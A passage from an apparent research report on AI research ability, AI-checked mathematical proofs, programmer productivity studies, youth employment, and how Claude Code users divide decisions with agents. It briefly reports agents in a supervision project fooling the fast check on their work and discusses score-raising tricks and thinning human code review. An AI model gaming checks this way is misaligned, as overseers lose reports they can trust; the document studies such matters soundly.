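The researcher had chosen poorly in all 129 moments behind the 64% score, so the score does not show that the model has better judgment than the researchers. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the AI suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both rates held in general, a researcher would have to choose as poorly as in the first set more than two-thirds of the time before Mythos Preview's suggestions were better on average. The low win rate in the second set also makes it unlikely that the judge simply favours Claude, although a milder bias is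 possible.

A bigger weakness is that nobody carried out the suggestions. The judge knew how the researcher's approach had turned out but had to guess how the alternative would have done.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids guesswork by running the experiments. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting the text on which to train a language model. The AI model being tested acts as the researcher and describes each experiment in words. A second AI system, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Because the coder is always the same, a better score must come from choosing better experiments or interpreting the results better. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia AI chip.

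Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task. The experts worked with the same coder and the same budget, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret them. For each task, the best expert attempt became the standard. The benchmark then compares the chip time that each side needs for the same result:

efficiency = expert's chip hours / AI model's chip hours

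If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the AI model reaches in 20, the model's efficiency is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. Most of the expert's cost was presumably salary.

This is better evidence of research ability than the next-step test, but it concerns efficiency more than discovery. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, measured without regard to chip time, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no sign of speeding up. So AI models have quickly become faster at reaching expert-level results, but their ability to surpass those results has improved much more slowly.

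An AI classifier sorted 540 of the models' submissions by novelty, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either, so this finding does not show a human advantage. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified a known method. Combining known methods may be the sensible approach when the goal is to raise a score with 40 chip hours.

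The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also entered their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how fast AI might come to improve itself. This raised the model's estimated chance that better research judgment alone could produce ever-faster progress from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that abilities TasteVal does not measure, such as choosing problems worth solving, improve as fast as those it does measure.

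### Choosing the problem

Direct evidence about that ability is much less favourable to AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced researchers to compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only judgments they felt strongly about. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, whereas another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

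Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, found much the same in management research, where eleven leading models did little better than chance at sorting research pitches by quality. But language models they trained on journals' publication decisions did better than both the leading models and human experts. The leading models may therefore lack suitable training, which AI companies could provide.

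Both studies measure agreement with people. Journal editors and senior researchers can be wrong about which ideas will matter, and a model trained to agree with them would learn their mistakes. Finding out whether a chosen problem was worth solving can take a decade, and by then the models under test would be obsolete.

Anthropic suggests that agents could make up for poor taste in research ideas by trying a very large number of them. If one idea in a hundred works and each costs a few dollars to try, a researcher who can tell good ideas from bad has only a small advantage. This works only if there is a reliable way to recognise the idea that worked, because otherwise the agent produces a hundred results that all look finished.

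### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs can be checked in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can verify every step. AI models used to produce proofs that looked right but had subtle gaps, and a proof with a gap fails Lean's check.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten solutions found by an AI model. People used the same model to turn the solutions into manuscripts, and the model then translated the arguments into Lean. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's prices.

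Two months later the numbers were much larger. Thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, and that each solution took about three hours of computing on average. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. Even if every manuscript solved a separate problem, the model produced publishable answers to fewer than one in five. A research assistant with that success rate would be useless if somebody had to read all the failures. OpenAI later withdrew three of the manuscripts, all from a group that had no Lean proofs.

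One of the October results was a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns optimisation problems that are too hard to solve exactly, so computers find approximate answers instead. The proof implies that for many of these problems, getting even slightly better answers than a standard method gives is as hard as solving them exactly. People chose the problem, the model found the proof, and Lean checked it.

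The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports her reaction that the text was bewildering but contained a completely new construction. TasteVal's finding that models only recombine known methods therefore does not apply to mathematics. When OpenAI published the results, apparently no person had yet understood more than a few of the proofs.

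After Lean checks a proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians were asking about and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces, establishes that the theory is mathematically sound, which is half of a famous prize problem. Five physicists confirmed that the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version written in ordinary language.

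The check can also take weeks. According to the OpenAI announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the model produced the Yang–Mills proof on 9 September and the company finished the Lean version on 16 October, more than five weeks later.

Long before AI models were involved, mathematicians had done much of the work of choosing problems by publishing lists of famous open ones. This may be why two companies can solve the same problem at the same time. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that a formula called the permanent is fundamentally harder to compute than a similar formula, the determinant. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the question as a warm-up for P versus NP, the central problem of computer science.

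The lists of problems could run short. The Defector opinion piece *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians come up with good new conjectures while struggling with old ones. If AI systems remove the struggle, people may lose some of their skill at choosing the next problems, though so far this is only a worry.

### Cryptography and software

Experts can also check a claimed weakness in a cryptographic scheme. HAWK, which was not yet in use, was a candidate for a new American standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a serious weakness in it in 60 hours, for about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

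The designers' reaction is strong evidence that the finding was correct. It is less clear how much credit the model deserves, because a researcher who steers an agent for 60 hours can make many of the important decisions.

In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, used Claude to write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Claude had to repair bugs in some of the libraries first. People set the aim and a proof checker verified the work. Such proofs used to take a great deal of labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

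Each of these proofs covers only the property in its statement. One shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it does not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. So a person who relies on the library has to understand which property a proof covers and whether that property is enough, but does not have to read the proof itself.

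### Why fields with fast, certain checks move first

Developers can use an automatic check to train an AI system. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) credits part of the progress in mathematics and programming to training that rewards outcomes a computer can verify. During the work, an agent can use the same check to see at once whether its last attempt helped. Afterwards, the check filters out the failures, so even an agent that usually fails is worth running.

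Once a proof is written in Lean's formal language, Lean can check it with little effort and catches nearly all errors of logic. A firm can then let an agent work alone and still have its proofs checked.

A check on research can be fast without being reliable. The agents in the supervision project fooled the fast check on their work. A clinical trial is slower but harder to fool.

| Work | How people find out whether it succeeded | How long that takes | What the check can miss |
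|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal task | A program scores the submission | Usually under ten minutes | Gains that are only luck |
| Supervision project | A server compares answers with hidden labels | Less than two hours to train a model, then a score | Tricks that raise the score without solving the problem |
| Yang–Mills proof | Lean checks the logic and experts check the statement | More than five weeks to finish the Lean version, then two weeks or more of review | Whether the result is important |
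| Rentosertib | Doctors compare patients in a clinical trial | Years | Rare or very late side effects |

Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. In September 2026 the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a drug can be approved. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). AI helped to find the drug, but patients still have to take it, doctors have to observe them, and regulators have to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

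A three-year drug trial gives the developer one statistical result about an average patient. In the same time, more than 150,000 TasteVal submissions could be scored one after another.

Amdahl's law also applies to drug development. In the United States, it takes an average of 10 to 15 years to get from identifying a biological target to an approved drug. If the search for a drug takes four of twelve years, making it instant would still leave eight years before approval. Anthropic concedes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

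AI could shorten the remaining years indirectly, by proposing drugs that fail less often or by designing better trials. If regulators let computer simulations replace some tests, someone would have to show that the simulations are reliable, which for a new kind of drug would probably still require testing in patients.

### Whether these systems are still narrow

AI systems now do research across a range of subjects that would be unusually broad for one person, whereas the gradual-integration scenario starts with systems that are fast but have narrow abilities. One internal OpenAI model produced the October results, mostly from a single prompt each, in fields as far apart as number theory and the theory of computation. Claude models have sped up training code, designed safety experiments, found a flaw in a signature scheme and written proofs about software.

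The systems still do well only in a narrow range of situations. In nearly all of these successes, people supplied a definite question and a way to recognise the answer. This is partly a choice, since OpenAI could ask a model to propose its own 4,000 problems, but the results on research proposals suggest that it also reflects a real weakness. One model found a construction unknown to people who had spent years looking for one, so François Chollet's picture of AI as automation that encodes human skills no longer fits such a model, but people set the goal in that case too.

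The limit is not sharp. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four TasteVal tasks without telling the AI models how the scoring worked or showing them any scores. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts whose results set the standard had known the scoring rule. In almost every run, the models built their own check, and Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test would contain. Because nobody had told the models how to measure success, they made that planning decision themselves.

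Wen and colleagues expect human work to move in the same direction, from proposing ideas to designing evaluations that agents cannot game. For now, they find that understanding the agents' solutions takes much less time than inventing them would have. They do not expect this to last if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then find methods that work but nobody can follow. The Yang–Mills committee was already in a similar position, though it could vouch for the answer because it understood the question.

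## Studies of workers and firms using AI

Most workers use AI for part of a job they already have, rather than handing it a whole research problem. Studies of these workers measure outcomes such as how long a task takes or how many people a firm hires. Programming has by far the most studies, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools log almost everything they do.

### The trial that found a slowdown

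The best-known result, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial run for METR in early 2025 with 16 programmers. They had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

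Listing the tasks beforehand makes the result hard to inflate. With AI, a programmer can write more lines of code without getting more done, but a bug described in advance is either fixed or not.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning forecast even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

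Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time giving the AI instructions, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that the AI could tell them little, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The models of the time handled codebases that large badly.

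The slowdown applies to those models and to experts working on familiar code. The mistaken belief matters more today because many claims about AI's benefits come from surveys in which workers estimate their own time savings.

### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it reported that AI had cut task times by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger and calls its data an unreliable signal.

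A trial like this needs people who will do half their work without AI. More programmers than before refused to do that, and those who refused were probably the ones AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers gave up less money by refusing.

Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six, so it would cut the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the programmer kept those four tasks out, the trial would measure no saving.

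Some programmers also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Timing tasks became difficult too, because a programmer who starts an agent and then works on something else cannot easily say how long the first task took.

The refusals are some evidence, but not proof, that AI now saves a lot of time, because the programmers in the first trial also liked a tool that was slowing them down. The refusals are also relevant to whether people would take back work they had delegated to AI. The programmers who refused could still work without AI, but one compared doing so to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

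### A company that told its programmers to double their output

Company records avoid the problem of recruitment because they cover everyone who works at the company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

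The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and continued to rise as they used it more.

The raw doubling also reflects other changes at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5 at the level of use reached in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and more productive developers may use it more.

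The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The setting was favourable because the company had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools. In code that the company had started before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and could have been due to chance. The slowdown that METR found was also in large, mature projects.

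The changes in code review matter more for the question of control. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that any human colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment in a human review fell from 39% to 21%.

People were reviewing more pull requests than before, even though the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number with a human reviewer rose from about 89 to about 211, while the number without one rose from about 11 to 99. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically. Under the rule for when checking is worthwhile, a firm drops checks because agents have improved or because checks have become too expensive, but here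 the volume of work outgrew the reviewers' capacity.

The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. This is limited reassurance, because a company reverses a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or the human reviewers may never have caught many. The developer who submitted a change may also have checked it, even if no other person reviewed it.

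The pressure on reviewers extends beyond this company. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78% of 239 respondents said that more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. These answers are also estimates, but people can probably judge the size of a review queue better than the time a tool has saved them.

### From written code to released software

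A completed pull request is still some way from a product that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and measured their output at several stages. They covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. With all three, output compared with no AI was as follows:

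| Stage | Output as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. This is the idea behind Amdahl's law, but they also model how well extra code can substitute for scarce human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor substitute.

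A single stage with equal weights shows what that number implies. If x is the amount of code and h the amount of human effort, both starting at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives an output of

y = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Multiplying the code by 2.8 while human effort stays the same raises output by 24%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. This example assumes equal weights, but with any weights, once code is plentiful, output can rise much further only if human effort increases or less of it is needed.

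Demirer and colleagues match each new AI user with a similar developer from exactly one year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. Any other change during that year could then look like an effect of AI, so they ran the same analysis on the adoption of non-AI coding tools.

The doubling at one company and the 30% rise in releases are compatible because they were measured at different points in the process. Both studies measured pull requests and found large increases. He and colleagues did not measure what the additional changes were worth to customers, and Demirer and colleagues' data leave out most of the internal and business software that such companies write. Releases also vary in how many changes they contain, so 30% more releases could bring users more than 30% more improvements.

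However, people's total use of new apps in the apps' first three months has not risen on any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, even though new apps have become more common on most of them. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or users need time to find the good ones. Similarly, an earlier estimate by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, is that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised programmers' quarterly output of code by only 3.6%.

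### When the work is done by hand

Software work is unusual because it happens entirely on a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested what AI advice adds to physical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Both groups worked on the same laboratory tasks for eight weeks without human guidance.

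AI made no significant difference to the main result. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. With only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and there were signs that the AI group got somewhat further through the steps. But the trial did not show the large improvement that the models' scores on written biology tests might have suggested. Novices lack laboratory practice as well as advice, which limits how much better advice alone can help them.

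### Young workers in exposed occupations

If AI does work that employers used to pay people for, the effect should eventually show up in employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, look for this effect in the records of ADP, an American payroll company. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They rank occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or assist with, and divide them into five groups.

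They find no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

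The shortfall arose because employers hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. Young people already in those occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before, and pay hardly changed. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to carry out tasks rather than to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. In EIG's *Looking for the Ladder*, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet call the AI explanation flawed. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google instead blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, while others pointed to remote work or overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic.

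Interest rates look like the weakest of these explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Their August paper adds that the gap between the most and least exposed occupations is about 18 percentage points whether or not they adjust for sensitivity to interest rates, and that it kept widening after rates peaked. However, the sensitivity measure comes from pre-2020 data and may suit factories better than offices. Leaving out technology firms also makes little difference, which is evidence against the overhiring explanation.

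Other objections are harder to answer:

- Exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic and began to lose ground in mid-2020, long before ChatGPT. Of a relative fall of about 30 points since then, the first 13 only undid the boom. The remaining 17 came after November 2022.
- Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. If graduate jobs weakened for some other reason, 9 is the better estimate. But AI may be best at exactly what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of its effect.
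- Remote work may make it harder to train beginners. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) describes research in which the effect of AI on hiring shrank sharply, often to nothing measurable, once remote work was taken into account. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that it persists in their payroll data, and nobody has fully explained the disagreement.
- The gap is much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll sample and 2 points, indistinguishable from zero, in the American Community Survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, so the payroll figure may be right for office work and wrong for the country.

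Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not avoids some of these problems. *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (Kishan, 2026) reports on a study of 41 countries by Bharat Chandar and Bouke Klein Teeselink. At companies that adopted AI, senior employment rose by 6.7% over five years and junior employment fell by 3%. But firms that adopt AI may differ in other ways. For instance, they may already have been growing.

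*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) deals with that difficulty by using the cycles in which firms buy software. These cycles follow a set calendar, so when a firm gets AI depends less on how its business is doing. Firms that adopted AI programming tools hired fewer early-career workers from outside and shifted their demand towards experienced staff, but departures did not rise. This is the best evidence so far that AI itself causes some of the decline in junior hiring. The study covers only the initial response of one kind of firm, so it does not show how much of the 19% is due to AI.

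### Tasks taken over and jobs lost

A job is a bundle of tasks, and an employer can hand some of them to AI without removing the job. Suppose AI takes over a quarter of the work of each of the online shop's eight programmers. That is as much work as two people do, but nobody has lost a job yet. The shop could use the time for improvements it had been putting off, leave two posts empty when people resign, or dismiss two programmers.

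So far, firms seem mostly to have chosen the first two options. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that permanent hiring of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations. Terminations fell too, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily was no different from elsewhere. In American data up to early 2026, *AI and the Two Margins of Work* finds that existing workplaces in exposed industries did not lose more jobs than those in similar industries. It also cites research by Bena, Bian and Giannetti that found about 20% more new companies in more exposed industries. On freelance platforms, clients still pay people for tasks that AI could do.

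Jobs that disappear in this way are hard to notice. A dismissed worker knows what happened and has colleagues who may object, whereas a graduate whom nobody hires can't tell whether AI, interest rates or a weak application was to blame, and has no workplace in which to strike. Jedlička's argument that people will organise against AI may therefore apply least to the group affected first.

Hiring fewer beginners could also weaken oversight. *Execution and Evaluation* distinguishes producing work from judging it, and predicts that AI will put pressure on the people who judge it. They already have more to check, as at the company that doubled its output, and there may later be fewer of them if fewer beginners gain experience. Catalini and colleagues also expect this shortage. No employment study has yet observed it, but it may be too early to see, since somebody who failed to find a first job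 at 23 when ChatGPT appeared is only about 27 today.

### Labour without a record of who decides

These studies provide good evidence that AI supplies labour. Using it leads to much more code and somewhat more finished software, and it probably does enough junior-level work for some firms to hire fewer beginners. The studies provide much less evidence about autonomy, mainly because of what each one compares.

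METR's trial randomised whether a programmer could use AI, but it did not vary what the AI could do without asking. Measures of exposure describe what AI could do in an occupation, and payroll records show only who is employed. If a law firm stops hiring junior staff, the data would look the same whether it gave their work to an unsupervised agent or to a partner who uses a chatbot and reads every line of its output.

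Demirer and colleagues separate agents that work alongside a developer from agents that work alone. Adding agents that work alone raised the increase in commits from 140% to 180%. But autocomplete and agents that work alongside developers had already raised releases by 10% and 20%, or about 30% together, so the agents that worked alone seem to have added very little to what users received. People still had to review these agents' pull requests.

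Of these studies, only the one by He and colleagues recorded a large-scale shift in who makes a decision. At the company they studied, the share of changes approved with a human colleague's involvement fell from nearly nine in ten to two in three within about a year. The company's records show who reviewed each change, but not whether a developer or an agent first decided the change was worth making.

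## How users divide decisions with AI agents

Conversations between users and AI agents often show which of them made a decision, unlike a company's records of finished changes. AI companies hold millions of these conversations. To protect users' privacy, the companies' researchers usually have an AI model read the conversations, and the researchers themselves see only the totals. The most detailed results come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers.

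### How long agents work before they stop

A turn in Claude Code starts when the agent begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

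Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than users give them, partly because METR had put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. Comparing that figure with the length of an agent's turns is weak evidence, as Anthropic partly concedes, because an agent may do several hours of human work in a 45-minute turn. Data from Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

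By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can approve all actions in advance. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

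### Why agents got longer turns and fewer checks

Better models are probably not the only reason the longest turns grew longer. If they were, the length should have jumped with each new model, but it rose smoothly. After mid-January, the longest turns shortened somewhat, to about 42 minutes, although the models had not got worse. A better model can also shorten turns by finishing the same work sooner.

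Users have also been giving agents harder tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for the requests that individual users sent to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of users who sent at least one request worth eight hours of work rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

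The requests themselves probably became more ambitious. Users who send more requests have more chances to send a long one, but that could explain only some of that rise. The share who sent at least one request worth an hour only doubled, from 35.4% to 70.2%. If similar users had sent enough extra requests of the same kind to cause that doubling, the eight-hour share would have risen to only about 6%. The data don't show whether Codex completed what users asked for.

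The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Anthropic suspects that the longest turns got shorter because the newcomers changed the mix of users and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

Selection is a bigger problem for the figures on approval, which compare accounts with different numbers of sessions, because people who dislike a tool stop using it. Suppose 100 people start, and 20 always approve everything in advance while 80 never do. If all 20 continue and 50 of the 80 quit, the rate rises from 20% to 40% even though nobody has changed their habits. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published it in February had averaged about five a day, which few casual users do.

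Part of the rise may also come from users discovering that they can change the default setting. Brookings' *The train has left the station* describes how programming agents keep stopping to ask for permission, and how users can turn these requests off with an option that includes the words "dangerously skip". Users may choose that option because they trust the agent or because they are tired of the requests.

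Trust influences some people's decisions. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One of them checked a system's work at first and stopped once it was doing a good job, which is sensible under the rule for when checking is worthwhile, if the work really was good. To learn how common this is, researchers would have to follow the same users over time and record when each one changed the setting.

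### Who plans and who executes

A user who approves an action has not necessarily chosen it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) therefore tried to count the decisions themselves, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

An AI model listed every meaningful decision in each transcript. It classified each one as a planning decision or an execution decision (for example, which files to change or which commands to run) and attributed it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

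Suppose a programmer at the online shop repairs the double charge in a session with ten planning decisions and forty execution decisions. At the average shares, the programmer makes seven of the planning decisions and eight of the execution decisions, and the agent makes the other three planning decisions and 32 execution decisions. The programmer's control depends largely on what those three planning decisions are. It is hardly affected if the agent only decided to search the payment code before the checkout page, but it is reduced much more if the agent decided that two charges an hour apart are not a fault, because that decision defines the problem.

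Claude tends to work longer without supervision when users delegate planning to it. It took about eight actions per turn in sessions where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 in sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

The model also rated each user's apparent expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precise the user's directions were, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse. An accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce counts as an expert at that task. In the results below, "verified success" means the user seems to have achieved the goal and the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests.

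| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions per instruction | 5 | 12 |
| Words of output per instruction | 600 | 3,200 |
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | over 30% |
| Verified success after the session ran into trouble | 4% | 15% |
| Failed without any code written, after trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Experts get more work out of each instruction, but much of the difference comes from what they work on. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale adds 9% more actions. Over four steps that is about 41%, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

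Users with an intermediate rating succeed nearly as often as experts, so most of the gain comes from no longer being a novice. Programming experience matters little. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. This supports the view that people can hand execution to an agent and stay in control as long as they understand what the work is for. It also means that losing that understanding would hurt a user more than forgetting how to code.

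### What a model can miss in a transcript

The 70% and 20% figures depend on how a model classified who made each decision, and some cases are ambiguous. In the earlier study, Claude stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). If Claude proposes two plans and the user types "the second", a classifier that credits the user with the planning decision is correct, but it misses the influence Claude had by choosing which plans to offer.

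Anthropic checked the classifiers against automatic records and found that more than 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. This is a good test of how well the model identifies programming, but not of how well it identifies whose idea something was. The classifiers also agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but that is a weak standard, and two models can make the same mistake. Anthropic says the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to establish whether the classifiers are right.

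The ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript, so one can influence the other. A user may look more expert because the session went smoothly and left little to correct. The transcript also leaves out what happened before and after the session. A manager may have chosen the project, and someone may have discarded the code the next day.

The largest gap is that the study covers only interactive sessions. Agents that run on a schedule or inside another program account for a substantial share of use, and those runs may have nobody present to make decisions. People's share of planning across all of Claude Code is therefore probably below 70%. A single seven-month average also cannot show whether that share is falling.

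### Delegation outside programming

The Economic Index, Anthropic's regular report on how people use Claude, extends the measurement to other kinds of work. It rates how much a conversation leaves to Claude's judgment on a scale from 1 to 5. Websites, games and presentations score high, while translations and calculations score low because the task largely determines the answer.

The rating depends heavily on the product. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, people left more to Claude in Claude Code than in the chat product or in Cowork, Anthropic's more general desktop agent. The average gap was 0.37 points, about two-thirds of it because people delegated more when doing the same task. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but a single instruction in Claude Code. Claude Code more often runs on the strongest models, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when all the products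 used Claude Sonnet.

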